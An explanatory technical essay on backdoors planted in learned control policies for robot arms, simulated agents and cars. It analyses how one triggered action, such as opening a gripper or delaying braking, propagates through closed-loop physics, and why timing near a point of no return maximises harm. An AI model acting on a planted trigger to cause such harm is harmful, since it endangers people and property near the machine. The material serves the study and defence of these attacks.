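# Closed-Loop Consequences of a Single Backdoored Action in Physical Control

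## What a triggered control step is and how it differs from a misclassification

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the model's input. An attacker plants it during training or by altering the finished model. Security researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, such as image-recognition networks. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, dates the first demonstration in a deep reinforcement learning agent (a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) to 2019. Targets now also include simulated walking robots and real robot arms. When such a model controls a machine, the attacker's chosen action sets something with mass in motion, and the motion continues after the pattern has gone.

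A robot arm is carrying a cup from a table to a tray. Ten times a second, a learned function called the policy receives a camera image and outputs the arm's next action. One cycle from image to movement is a control step. Each movement changes what the camera records next, so the arm operates in a closed loop. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed).

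Suppose an attacker has tied the sight of a blue cube, the trigger, to the command "open the gripper". Yu and colleagues define a backdoored policy as one whose actions approximately match those of a clean policy on ordinary inputs and approximately match the attacker's target behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger.

### Why a controller's error is different

A backdoored classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign makes one error. In a test, that label doesn't affect which image comes next. An error rate of 2% on a thousand images means 20 errors, and their order doesn't matter.

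The arm's actions affect its later inputs, so those inputs aren't fixed in advance. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the next state depends on the present state and the action just taken. If the gripper opens at step 40, the cup is somewhere else at step 41, so the camera records a different image and the policy returns a different action. This happens even though the trigger cube has gone and the network is working as its designers intended. From then on, a clean policy in the same position would do the same, but the run has still gone off course.

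Yu and colleagues argue that backdoors in controllers are especially dangerous because sequential decisions and complex dynamics can amplify a small shift in behaviour into a catastrophe. They offer this as a reason for building defences and do not measure how one deviation grows. Feedback can also correct the deviation. If the triggered action pushes a cup a centimetre to the left, the next image shows the cup in its new position, and a competent policy steers it back. A classifier that mislabels a stop sign has no later step in which to correct the error.

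### The cost of one triggered action

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that puts a price on a single action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the machine takes action a in state s and the policy then acts without further triggers. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The cost of a triggered action a′ is

C(s, a′) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a′),

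where π(s) is the action that the policy would normally have taken. The state s is the physical one, meaning the positions and velocities of arm and cup. The cube changes the policy's input and leaves the cup where it is.

After the triggered step, the backdoored policy is still in control, and even without its trigger it may perform slightly worse than a clean copy. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models for simulated robots and found that the models kept about 91% of clean performance on average when no trigger was present.

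In an invented example of the formula, placing the cup upright on the tray earns 100 points, each control step subtracts 1 point, rewards are not discounted, and a broken cup ends the run.

- The fingers have just closed around the cup, which still stands on the table, and the job needs another 40 steps. The normal action is worth 100 − 40 = 60. The trigger opens the gripper for one step, the cup stays where it is, and the policy closes the fingers again. That wastes two steps, so the triggered action is worth 58 and its cost is 2.
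- The arm holds the cup half a metre above a stone floor with 20 steps to go. The normal action is worth 80. The gripper opens, the cup breaks, and the run ends with −1 (counting the fall as part of the same step). The cost is 81.
- The cup stands on the tray and the policy was about to let go anyway. The triggered action is the normal action, and the cost is exactly 0.

The same command can have different consequences depending on when it is issued. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the video game Pong. Moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm when the ball is far away, because there is time to correct it, but the same move can lose a point when the ball is close.

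Their own measure, true criticality, is the expected drop in reward when random actions replace the policy's for n steps and the policy then resumes. For n = 1, this is C averaged over all available actions, including the policy's own choice. The average suits their purpose of telling human supervisors when to pay attention, but it understates the harm a backdoor can do. If one of ten actions lowers the expected reward by 81 and the other nine have no effect on it, the criticality is 8.1, but a backdoor that triggers the bad action causes the full drop of 81. Even with random actions, the risk is concentrated in a small share of moments. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the expected loss exceeds a set tolerance.

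Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The state seems uncritical, yet one sudden turn of the wheel can put the car into a wall. One option they describe is to weight each action by the probability that the policy will take it, which makes the road look safe again for a good driver. This is sensible for a policy without a backdoor. For a backdoored policy, it gives little or no weight to the harmful action, because the attacker can choose one the policy would otherwise never take.

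If the trigger recurs, the total expected loss is the (discounted) sum of C over the triggered steps, provided each C is evaluated at the state the attacked run has reached. Opening the gripper thirty times therefore need not cause thirty times the loss of opening it once, because if the first opening breaks the cup, the other 29 add no further loss.

C can be measured in a simulator. Grushin and colleagues run the simulation up to the moment in question and save the state. They let the policy continue undisturbed, then return to the saved state and repeat the run many times with random replacement actions. Using one fixed action instead of random ones gives C. They stop each run after h steps. If rewards keep the same distribution over time, the expected relative error from stopping early is γ^h, so at γ = 0.99 an error below 1% takes 459 steps. The method needs a simulator that can restore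 a saved state or reach it again by replaying the run. Nobody can return a real cup to the same position and velocity in mid-air, so physical trials can only compare groups of similar runs.

C also inherits any flaws in the reward. If the designers set no penalty for spilling hot coffee on somebody's hand, a scald adds nothing to C. And because Q is an average, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points counts the same as a certain loss of 10.

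### Action-level and policy-level backdoors

The cup example assumes that the trigger forces one particular action whenever it is active. Dai and colleagues call this an action-level backdoor. In a policy-level backdoor, the attacker wants a long-term result, such as the lowest possible reward, and does not care which actions produce it. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, mapping each trigger to either one target action or one target policy. In its driving examples, a policy-level trigger redirects a car from a school to a hospital by any route, and an action-level trigger makes the car turn sharply at a critical moment.

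A policy-level backdoor might make the arm carry the cup to the sink, while an action-level backdoor makes it open the gripper. *DropVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) forces a VLA to take this same action.

The difference determines whether C applies, because C assumes that the normal policy is back in control one step later. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, uses a policy-level definition in which the agent follows one policy designed to win and, when triggered, another designed to lose. Under that definition, the loss depends on how long the losing policy stays in control, and the first wrong action may contribute little to it.

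The distinction is blurry in practice. Li and colleagues trained a robot model to respond to its trigger with an entire sequence of actions, such as picking up a piece of fried chicken and putting it in the rubbish bin. The attacker sets the value of every action, as in an action-level backdoor, but the robot ends up performing a different task. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could also steer a car to a new destination by repeatedly using an action-level trigger, without retraining.

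One danger of action-level backdoors, according to Dai and colleagues, is that a single action at a critical moment, such as an abrupt turn at a crowded intersection, could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The claim is plausible, but they didn't test it on cars. Their experiments involve simulated walkers, a maze, a kitchen and a hand with a pen.

### What "single" can mean

A claim about one triggered action is hard to interpret until we know what counts as one action. Suppose the arm still makes ten control steps a second but now uses action chunking, so the network outputs eight actions at once and the arm carries out all eight before the network runs again.

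One triggered observation is one camera frame with the cube in it. Under chunking, the network receives only every eighth frame, so a cube that appears for a single frame will most likely have no effect. In a policy with memory, the effect can outlast the frame. The models that Dai and colleagues attacked take a short history of states and actions as input. In one variant of the attack, which they call a persistent backdoor, a single triggered state led to the target action for a set number of further steps. At 15 further steps, the attack still scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on three simulated walking robots, on a scale that combines attack success with normal performance. The effect could last only while the triggered state remained in the history, which covered fewer than 20 steps.

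One inference is one run of the network. It yields one action in a policy without chunking and eight in the arm described here.

One action chunk is therefore 0.8 seconds of movement. *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, identifies chunking as a weakness of many current VLAs, because the robot carries out the whole chunk without new visual feedback and small errors in each step accumulate. The control loop is open during the chunk, so the policy cannot correct these errors until the chunk ends.

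An onlooker would probably call one continuous appearance of the cube a single event. If the cube is on the table for three seconds before someone takes it away, that appearance covers 30 control steps and three or four inferences, which produce 24 or 32 forced actions. Up to seven of those actions come after the cube is gone.

Some triggers also need several observations to set off even one wrong action. Yu and colleagues distinguish these sequential triggers, such as a series of moves by another player over four steps, from instant ones, such as a patch of pixels in one frame.

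### Matching actions and actual harm

Papers on backdoors usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered trials that count as successful. Dai and colleagues compute theirs over 100 episodes, inserting the trigger at one step in each. They count an attack as successful if every component of the model's output at that step is within a fixed tolerance of the target action. Ma and colleagues similarly count successes per appearance of the trigger.

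Nothing that happens after the triggered step enters either formula. One could switch the simulator off at that instant and get the same ASR. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Dai and colleagues report an ASR of 1.000 on two of their three model types, which means that the output matched the target in every test episode. Whether the runner stumbled is a separate question. (They did track total reward in another test, with repeated and longer triggers.)

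In the cup example, the same ASR can produce very different expected losses depending on when the cube appears. Suppose the ASR is 0.72, about the average that Dai and colleagues report over all tasks and models, and that a miss causes no loss. If the cube appears at random moments, 90% of them with the cup on the table (a loss of 2 points) and 10% with the cup in the air (a loss of 81 points), the expected loss is 0.72 × 9.9, or about 7 points. If the cube appears only while the cup is in the air, the expected loss is about 58 points.

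An attack that counts as a failure can still cause harm. For example, an arm that opens its gripper nine-tenths of the way may well drop the cup. In the pen task, the simulated hand's actions have 24 components, and a trial counts as a failed attack if even one component is outside the tolerance, however close the other 23 are. When Dai and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on clean data as a defence, its attack success rate fell to nearly zero, but they noticed that its output stayed close to the target action.

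Ma and colleagues measured outcomes directly in six standard control tasks, separately from their ASR. With the trigger on, a cart that had balanced a pole for about 495 steps on average dropped it after 10 or 11, and a simulated lunar lander failed every time. They kept the trigger on continuously in all six tasks, so the results don't show the effect of a single triggered step.

Li and colleagues use three different success rates for different attacks: the share of trials in which the task fails, the share in which the arm stays still throughout, and the share in which it carries out the attacker's full sequence. They apply the stillness measure to a backdoor that opens the gripper, but it is a rather poor fit, since their own pictures of that attack show the arm dropping a piece of food midway through the task. They also point out that a trial can fail because of the attack or because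 the model wasn't good enough. One of their backdoored models, SpatialVLA, completed only 14% to 23% of its trigger-free runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. If every failure counted as a successful attack, an attack on that model would have a success rate of roughly 80% before any trigger had appeared. Reports of task-failure rates should therefore include at least the same model's failure rate without the trigger.

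## Speed, distance and the moment after which a wrong action cannot be undone

The harm from one triggered action depends on how fast things are moving at the time and how much room they have. For a car braking in a straight line or an object in free fall, a few lines of mechanics are enough to calculate the outcome without a simulator.

### Braking half a second late

A car travelling at speed v brakes with a constant deceleration a. Its speed falls evenly to zero over a time v/a, so its average speed while braking is v/2, and its stopping distance is

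d = (v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a.

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) uses the formula to mark off a stretch of track in front of an obstacle. A robot that enters this stretch at speed v will hit the obstacle whatever it does afterwards.

Suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² and a stationary obstacle lies exactly one stopping distance ahead, so the car must brake now. A trigger makes the policy hold its speed for 0.5 s, after which the car brakes as hard as it can. If the delay is τ, the car uses up vτ metres before it starts to slow down, and it is short of stopping room by that amount. Those missing metres would have taken off the last part of its speed, so it hits the obstacle at

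v_hit = √(2a × vτ).

| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance lost in 0.5 s | Impact speed | Gap left if the car had 10 m to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 28.6 m | 10 m | 11.8 m/s | 0 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7.1 m | 5 m | 8.4 m/s | 5 m |

With 10 m of spare distance, the same delay causes no collision at either speed, though the faster car stops with its bumper at the obstacle.

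The faster car hits harder, even though it has lost 65% of its kinetic energy by impact, compared with 30% for the slower car. Below 7 m/s the formula no longer applies, because the car reaches the obstacle before the half second is over and hits it at full speed.

At ten control steps a second, a half-second delay is five triggered steps. If only one step is triggered, the faster car loses 2 m of braking distance and hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s. A fifth of the delay still produces 45% of the impact speed, because impact speed grows with the square root of the delay. Holding speed is also a fairly mild wrong action. If the trigger instead makes the car accelerate at 3 m/s² for the half second, the impact speed rises from 11.8 to 14.4 m/s.

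### Time to collision, and time left to act

Road-safety researchers often describe such situations by the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972. The car at 20 m/s must start braking 28.6 m from the obstacle, when the time to collision is 28.6/20, or 1.43 s. If the driver waits any longer, the car cannot stop in time.

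A vehicle moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It must start braking before the time to collision falls below v/2a, so the deadline comes earlier at higher speed. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, mention an alarm threshold of 1.5 s used in earlier work. If the obstacle is stationary and the brakes give 7 m/s², an alarm at 1.5 s is early enough below 21 m/s and too late above it. At 30 m/s, it would sound 0.64 s after the last moment when braking could prevent the collision.

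Time to collision also assumes that both parties keep their present speed and heading, but a triggered action changes one of these for one party. Two cars driving 5 m apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision until the rear one accelerates. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that the measure can underestimate the risk when vehicles accelerate or brake, and also measures the constant deceleration needed to prevent the collision. After the half-second delay, the faster car has 18.6 m left and would need to brake at 10.8 m/s², while the slower car has 2.1 m left and would need 23.3 m/s². Their brakes give 7 m/s², so neither can stop in time.

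A driver who can't stop in time may still be able to steer clear. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines a time to brake, a time to steer and a time to "kickdown" (accelerate hard), each the latest moment when that manoeuvre can still prevent the collision. The time to react is the latest of the three. Ignoring the car's length and the time its tyres take to build up sideways force, a 2 m swerve at 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 s. The car at 20 m/s covers 15.1 m in that time and has 18.6 m left after the delay, so it can get past if 2 m is enough and the next lane is empty. The car at 10 m/s needs 7.6 m but has only 2.1 m left, so it can neither stop nor swerve in time.

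*Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that checking only some of the possible manoeuvres cannot establish that no escape exists. The braking calculations alone would have led to the conclusion that neither car could avoid a collision.

### Opening the gripper for a tenth of a second

A robot arm holds an object 0.8 m above the floor, and a trigger opens the gripper for one control step of 0.1 s. Ignoring air resistance and the time the fingers take to move, the object falls

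½gt² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m,

or 5 cm, and is then moving at about 1 m/s. It lands √(2h/g) ≈ 0.4 s after the release, at √(2gh) ≈ 4 m/s. The policy has about three more control steps before that happens.

The policy's next action may well be to close the gripper. This is the opposite of the triggered command, but it moves only the fingers, and the object is no longer between them. The object accelerates downwards at g whatever the fingers do, so the hand would have to catch up with it. Even an arm that could accelerate and brake at 2g would draw level only after the object had fallen 57 cm. The arm would then need another 57 cm to stop, with only 23 cm available.

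A wrong action is much easier to undo when the arm is holding nothing. The arm's commands are changes in position, so if a triggered action moves the hand 1 cm to the left, a command to move 1 cm to the right cancels it. The detour takes two control steps and has no lasting effect, provided the hand didn't knock anything over.

Height matters for the drop the way spare distance matters for the car. An object released 1 cm above a table lands within 0.05 s at 0.4 m/s. If it stays upright, it is still between the fingers when they close again.

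### Making "point of no return" precise

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) define such a state as one from which the machine eventually collides with an obstacle, no matter what trajectory it follows. The state includes velocity as well as position, and the definition takes account of how the obstacles move.

Moving obstacles can enlarge the danger zone. Fraichard considers a robot on a straight track with an object coming towards it at speed v_b. The robot must stop and then reverse until it is retreating at v_b, and the distance it needs is (v + v_b)²/2a. If both are moving at 10 m/s and the robot can accelerate at 7 m/s² in either direction, it needs 28.6 m, compared with 7.1 m for a stationary obstacle.

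LaValle's robotics textbook describes the same set of states in *The region of inevitable collision* (2020). For what he calls driftless systems, which stay put unless a command moves them, the set contains only the collisions themselves. A slow, empty arm is roughly driftless, but a falling cup or a fast car keeps moving without any command. LaValle also gives the example of a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a network of corridors. If there is no way out and no room to turn, the collision became inevitable at the entrance or even earlier, though the aeroplane may fly on for some time before it crashes.

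Control engineers express the same idea with backward reachable sets. They start from a set of failure states, such as all positions in which two cars overlap, and work backwards to find the earlier states that lead there. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish reachable sets from reachable tubes. A reachable set contains the states from which the system reaches failure at exactly a given time, while a reachable tube contains those from which it reaches failure at any time up to then. The tube is the natural choice for crashes, since it hardly matters whether a car hits a wall after exactly two seconds or a little earlier.

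The definition also has to specify whose control counts, and whether every possible control must lead to the outcome or just one. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016), a state belongs to the set only if every possible control leads to failure. Other work includes a state if some control leads to the outcome. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, compute the traffic states from which another driver can bring about the trigger conditions of a backdoored car. A crash may still be avoidable from those states, so only the first kind of set marks a point of no return.

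The point of no return is the control step at which the machine enters B, the tube of unavoidable failures. By definition, at least one other action at that step would have kept it outside. For a car that can only brake, with a stationary obstacle at distance d, B consists of all states with d < v²/2a. The car in the first example starts exactly on the boundary, so it passes the point of no return as soon as the half-second delay begins. With 5 m to spare at 20 m/s, the car would pass that point 0.25 s into the delay.

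Many versions of the calculation include disturbances, such as wind or another driver, and assume the worst case. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines its tube as the states from which the system inevitably fails under a worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. This is sensible when designing a safety margin, but it makes the tube larger by including states from which the machine would escape if the other driver behaved normally. If a triggered action moves a car into this larger tube, the car may still avoid failure, but only if the disturbance is milder than the worst case.

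Computing B is easy for the car, which has one distance and one speed. A cup and a robot hand, even without their rotations, together have six position coordinates and six velocity components. With 100 grid values for each number, the car needs 10⁴ points and the cup and hand need 10²⁴. Bansal and colleagues call this exponential growth the main challenge of the method, and much of their tutorial covers ways to split a large problem into smaller ones. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) computes inevitable collision states directly and gives an algorithm for surroundings that don't move.

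After an accident the problem is simpler, because investigators can look up what the other vehicles did. Yan and colleagues take the recorded paths of the surrounding traffic and use an optimisation program to check, for each moment of the trip, whether any sequence of braking and steering would have avoided a collision. If the program finds none, they label the moment "collision unavoidable". The same method could show whether a triggered action made a crash unavoidable or came when it already was. The method uses a simplified model of the car and assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted differently over the short period checked. It also checks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss a later collision. Fraichard shows that a robot with this limit can accept a position because braking delays the collision until after the period it checks.

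### What depends on the policy

Failure is certain from any state inside B, however good the policy is, but avoiding failure from a state outside B still depends on the policy taking the right actions. In the example with 10 m to spare, the car at 20 m/s avoids the collision only if the policy brakes at the full 7 m/s² as soon as the trigger has gone. If it brakes at a more comfortable 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop but has only 28.6 m, and it hits the obstacle at 13.1 m/s. How hard the policy brakes can't be worked out from the mechanics, because it depends on how the network responds to an obstacle that is suddenly much closer than obstacles usually get when the policy is driving.

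The calculations also assume that the wrong action occurs, so the stopping distance is the same whether an attack works in 72% of trials or in all of them. Only tests on a particular network can establish whether a particular pattern makes it hold its speed for half a second.

### A safe distance that relies on the car's own behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets rules for a car's behaviour instead of assuming the best possible controller. One of them is a minimum following distance. A rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f, and the front car may suddenly brake at up to a_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even accelerate, at up to a_acc. It then brakes at a_min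 or harder until it stops. The safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 a_min) − v_f²/(2 a_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², a_min = 7 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16.75 m. These values are only illustrative, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time and then brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car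 in front from behind, as long as the front car brakes no harder than a_max and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, includes the same requirement in its models.

A triggered action can break the assumption that the rear car will carry out this response. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can, which is within the rules, and the trigger keeps the rear car accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second beyond the response time. By the time the rear car starts to brake, it has covered 21 m and is moving at 22 m/s. It would have needed a gap of 30.6 m, almost 14 m more than the supposedly safe gap.

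The guarantee still holds for some triggered actions. The formula allows the rear car half a second to respond before it brakes, and the proof holds whatever causes the delay. At 20 m/s the first term of the formula is 10 m, the same spare distance that made the late braking harmless earlier. If the car normally takes 0.2 s to react, a wrong action that delays braking by up to another 0.3 s does no harm, provided it stays within the acceleration limit.

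Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which covers hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. RSS covers only nominal safety. A backdoor fits neither category neatly, because the network runs without a fault but makes a dangerous decision that someone planted in it. If a separate program enforces the RSS rule by checking every command and replacing the dangerous ones, the car may still brake in time. But if engineers have only trained the policy to keep its distance, the proof no longer applies when the trigger appears.

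### Broken cups and failed tasks

People use "irreversible" to mean two things. Physical irreversibility means damage or injury that no later action can undo, such as a broken cup or a scalded hand. Task irreversibility means that the episode can no longer succeed, even if nothing in the room is damaged.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* distinguishes avoid problems, in which the target set contains the failures, from reach problems, in which it contains the goal. If failure means damage, physical harm becomes unavoidable when the machine enters the tube of an avoid problem. The tube of a reach problem is the set of states from which the machine can still get to the goal in time, so the task is lost when the machine leaves it.

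Suppose an arm has 60 control steps to put a plastic cup on a tray and needs 40. If it drops the cup and takes 30 steps to retrieve it, the episode fails although the cup is undamaged. With a limit of 100 steps, the same drop would only cause a delay. Whether an action counts as irreversible can therefore depend on the experimenter's time limit. Conversely, an arm can permanently scratch the table and still deliver the cup on time, in which case the episode succeeds. LaValle describes a case similar to the dropped cup, in which a car that cannot reverse has driven into a dead-end alley. The car cannot continue its journey, but it can stop and stay there without hitting anything, so he calls it trapped and leaves it out of the region of inevitable collision.

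A collision is not always physically irreversible. A bumper that touches a wall at walking pace may be unmarked, and an object that lands at 4 m/s may or may not break, depending on what it and the floor are made of. The equations of motion give the speed of impact, but a person must decide which impacts belong in the failure set. In *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi require only that a robot be at rest if a collision is inevitable, because they consider an absolute guarantee generally impossible for robots with a limited field of view in unknown, changing surroundings. A trigger that stops the robot on a level crossing would meet this standard, even though a train could then hit it.

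In *SilentDrift*, Xu and colleagues use "point of no return" to mean the point after which a robot arm will fail its task. Their backdoor gradually shifts the hand during its final approach so that it closes beside the object, and they call failure inevitable because the policy cannot correct an action chunk that is already under way. Once the chunk ends, though, the object is usually still on the table and undamaged, and a policy with steps left could open the hand and try again. Triggering the backdoor at the last possible moment is not always the most harmful choice, since Xu and colleagues also report that a trigger late enough in the approach leaves too little movement for the drift to cause a miss.

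## How one deviation grows or dies away

A machine outside the tube of unavoidable failures can still fail a few seconds later if the policy doesn't close the gap that the triggered action opened. That gap is the deviation, the difference between the state the machine reaches after a triggered action and the state the same run would have reached without it. In the simplest model, the deviation e changes by a constant factor λ at every control step:

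e(t+1) = λe(t), and therefore e(t) = λ^t e(0).

Suppose a triggered action leaves a robot hand 1 cm from where it should be. With λ = 0.8, the deviation halves about every three steps, and after 50 steps it is about 0.00001 cm. With λ = 1.1, it doubles about every seven steps and reaches about 1.2 m after 50 steps. With λ = 1, the hand stays 1 cm off.

The value of λ depends on both the machine and the policy. If the policy measures the hand's position and moves it back by k times the deviation at every step, then λ = 1 − k. A policy that corrects a fifth of the deviation each time has λ = 0.8, and one that makes no correction has λ = 1. Increasing k helps only up to a point. At k = 2.1, the hand overshoots and ends up 1.1 times as far away on the other side, so the deviation grows even though every correction is in the right direction.

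### A definition of stability that fits a triggered action

In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance stays limited and dies away. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong version of this idea that compares two runs of the same machine. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, after t steps, the distance between the runs is at most

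Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u_k′‖,

where x₁ and x₁′ are the starting states, u_k and u_k′ are the inputs at step k, and the sum runs over all steps up to t. With a policy in the loop, the inputs are whatever somebody adds to the policy's own commands. One triggered action is exactly such an addition. The two runs start in the same state and their inputs differ at one step only, so m steps later the deviation is at most Cρ^m times the difference between the triggered command and the normal one. With C = 2, ρ = 0.8 and a command that is 5 cm wrong, the deviation never exceeds 10 cm and is at most 1.1 cm ten steps later.

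The constant C allows a deviation to grow temporarily. Simchowitz and colleagues use a machine in one proof that has two state variables and multiplies the deviation by a matrix at each step. For one choice of the machine's parameter, the matrix has rows (1.5, 0.75) and (−0.75, 0). Both eigenvalues are 0.75, so every deviation eventually dies away. But a deviation of 1 in the first variable grows to an overall size of 2.1 over three steps before shrinking, and an experimenter who stopped measuring then would wrongly conclude that the machine was unstable.

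This definition covers any pair of states, and inputs of any size. A robot holding a cup doesn't satisfy it, because a large enough error makes the robot drop the cup, and nothing brings it back. Real machines are usually stable only for deviations below a certain size.

### Motor limits and contact

The region of attraction is the set of states from which a policy brings the machine back to its intended course. An invented example shows how a weak motor limits it. Left alone, the machine multiplies any deviation by 1.1 at every step. The policy moves it back by 0.3 times the deviation, so λ = 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. However, the motor can't move it by more than 1 cm per step. Once the deviation exceeds 3.3 cm, the policy asks for more than the motor can deliver, and the rule becomes

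e(t+1) = 1.1e(t) − 1, in centimetres.

From 9 cm the machine still returns, but it takes 20 steps to reach 3.3 cm, while the linear model with λ = 0.8 predicts five. At 10 cm the motor exactly cancels the drift. At 11 cm the deviation grows even though the motor pulls in the right direction at full power.

The region of attraction therefore ends at 10 cm. This is also the point of no return, since no available command could recover the machine from farther out. A policy that never moved the machine by more than 0.5 cm per step would have a region of only 5 cm, so it could not recover the machine from 7 cm, although the first policy could.

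If a trigger drives this machine at full power in the wrong direction for one step, the deviation is 1 cm and the policy easily corrects it. After seven such steps the deviation is 9.5 cm, just inside the region from which the policy can recover. After eight it is 11.4 cm, and the policy can no longer recover. Tests with triggers of up to seven steps would show full recovery every time and would not reveal the failure at eight.

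Contact between solid objects makes the outcome change abruptly as the deviation grows. If a hand's intended path clears a cup by 1 cm, a 9 mm deviation towards the cup does no harm, but an 11 mm deviation knocks it over. The hand may then return to its path at λ = 0.8 while the cup stays on its side, so measuring the hand alone would show a successful recovery. Contact can also remove a deviation, for example when closing fingers push an off-centre cup back to the middle.

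### A heading error of two degrees

Deviations can also grow steadily, without being multiplied at each step. A car pointing 2 degrees away from its lane's direction moves sideways at v × sin 2°, which is 0.70 m/s at 20 m/s and 0.35 m/s at 10 m/s. If the car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, it has 0.9 m on each side. Without correction, it reaches the edge of the lane in 1.3 s at the higher speed and 2.6 s at the lower one, after about 26 m of road in both cases. The heading error stays at 2 degrees (λ = 1) and adds the same sideways distance at every step. If the wheels stay turned, the heading error grows too, and the sideways distance grows roughly with the square of time.

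The policy has to start correcting before the margin is gone, because stopping the drift also takes distance. With a comfortable sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², it takes another 0.24 m at 20 m/s and 0.06 m at 10 m/s. The correction therefore has to start within 0.94 s at 20 m/s and within 2.4 s at 10 m/s.

The heading error from one wrong steering command also depends on speed. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 7 m/s² and build up that force at once, a control step of 0.1 s adds 0.7 m/s of sideways speed. This is a heading error of 2 degrees at 20 m/s and 4 degrees at 10 m/s, and the car leaves its lane equally soon in both cases. Halving the speed doubles that time only if the heading error stays the same, for instance because the steering can't turn fast enough to use all the grip.

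### Compounding error in policies that learn by imitation

In these examples, the policy's response to a deviation is known, but a neural network's response depends on its training. Most VLAs learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, usually a person operating the robot, and train the network to reproduce the expert's actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the main safety challenges of these models, because one perception failure or manipulated input can spread through a long sequence of actions. Most theory on compounding errors concerns mistakes that a policy makes because it learned imperfectly, so only some of it applies to an error that an attacker imposes.

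Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert. Along the expert's path, the policy makes Tε mistakes on average. After a mistake it may see images unlike any in its training data, so the bound allows for the worst case, in which every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T of those, and Tε × T = T²ε.

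Some problems come close to this worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. His formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a process in which each slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip reverses it. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, while the bound allows up to 10 and slips without after-effects would give 0.1.

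The quadratic growth doesn't carry over to a single triggered action. T appears twice in the bound because a longer task gives a learned policy more chances to make an error and more time for each error to cause losses. An attacker causes only one error, so only the second effect remains, and the worst case is the loss over the remaining steps. But the small factor ε also disappears, because the attacker forces the error. A policy that makes one mistake in 100,000 steps has a small bound on the loss from its own errors, but that bound doesn't cover an error that somebody else forces on it.

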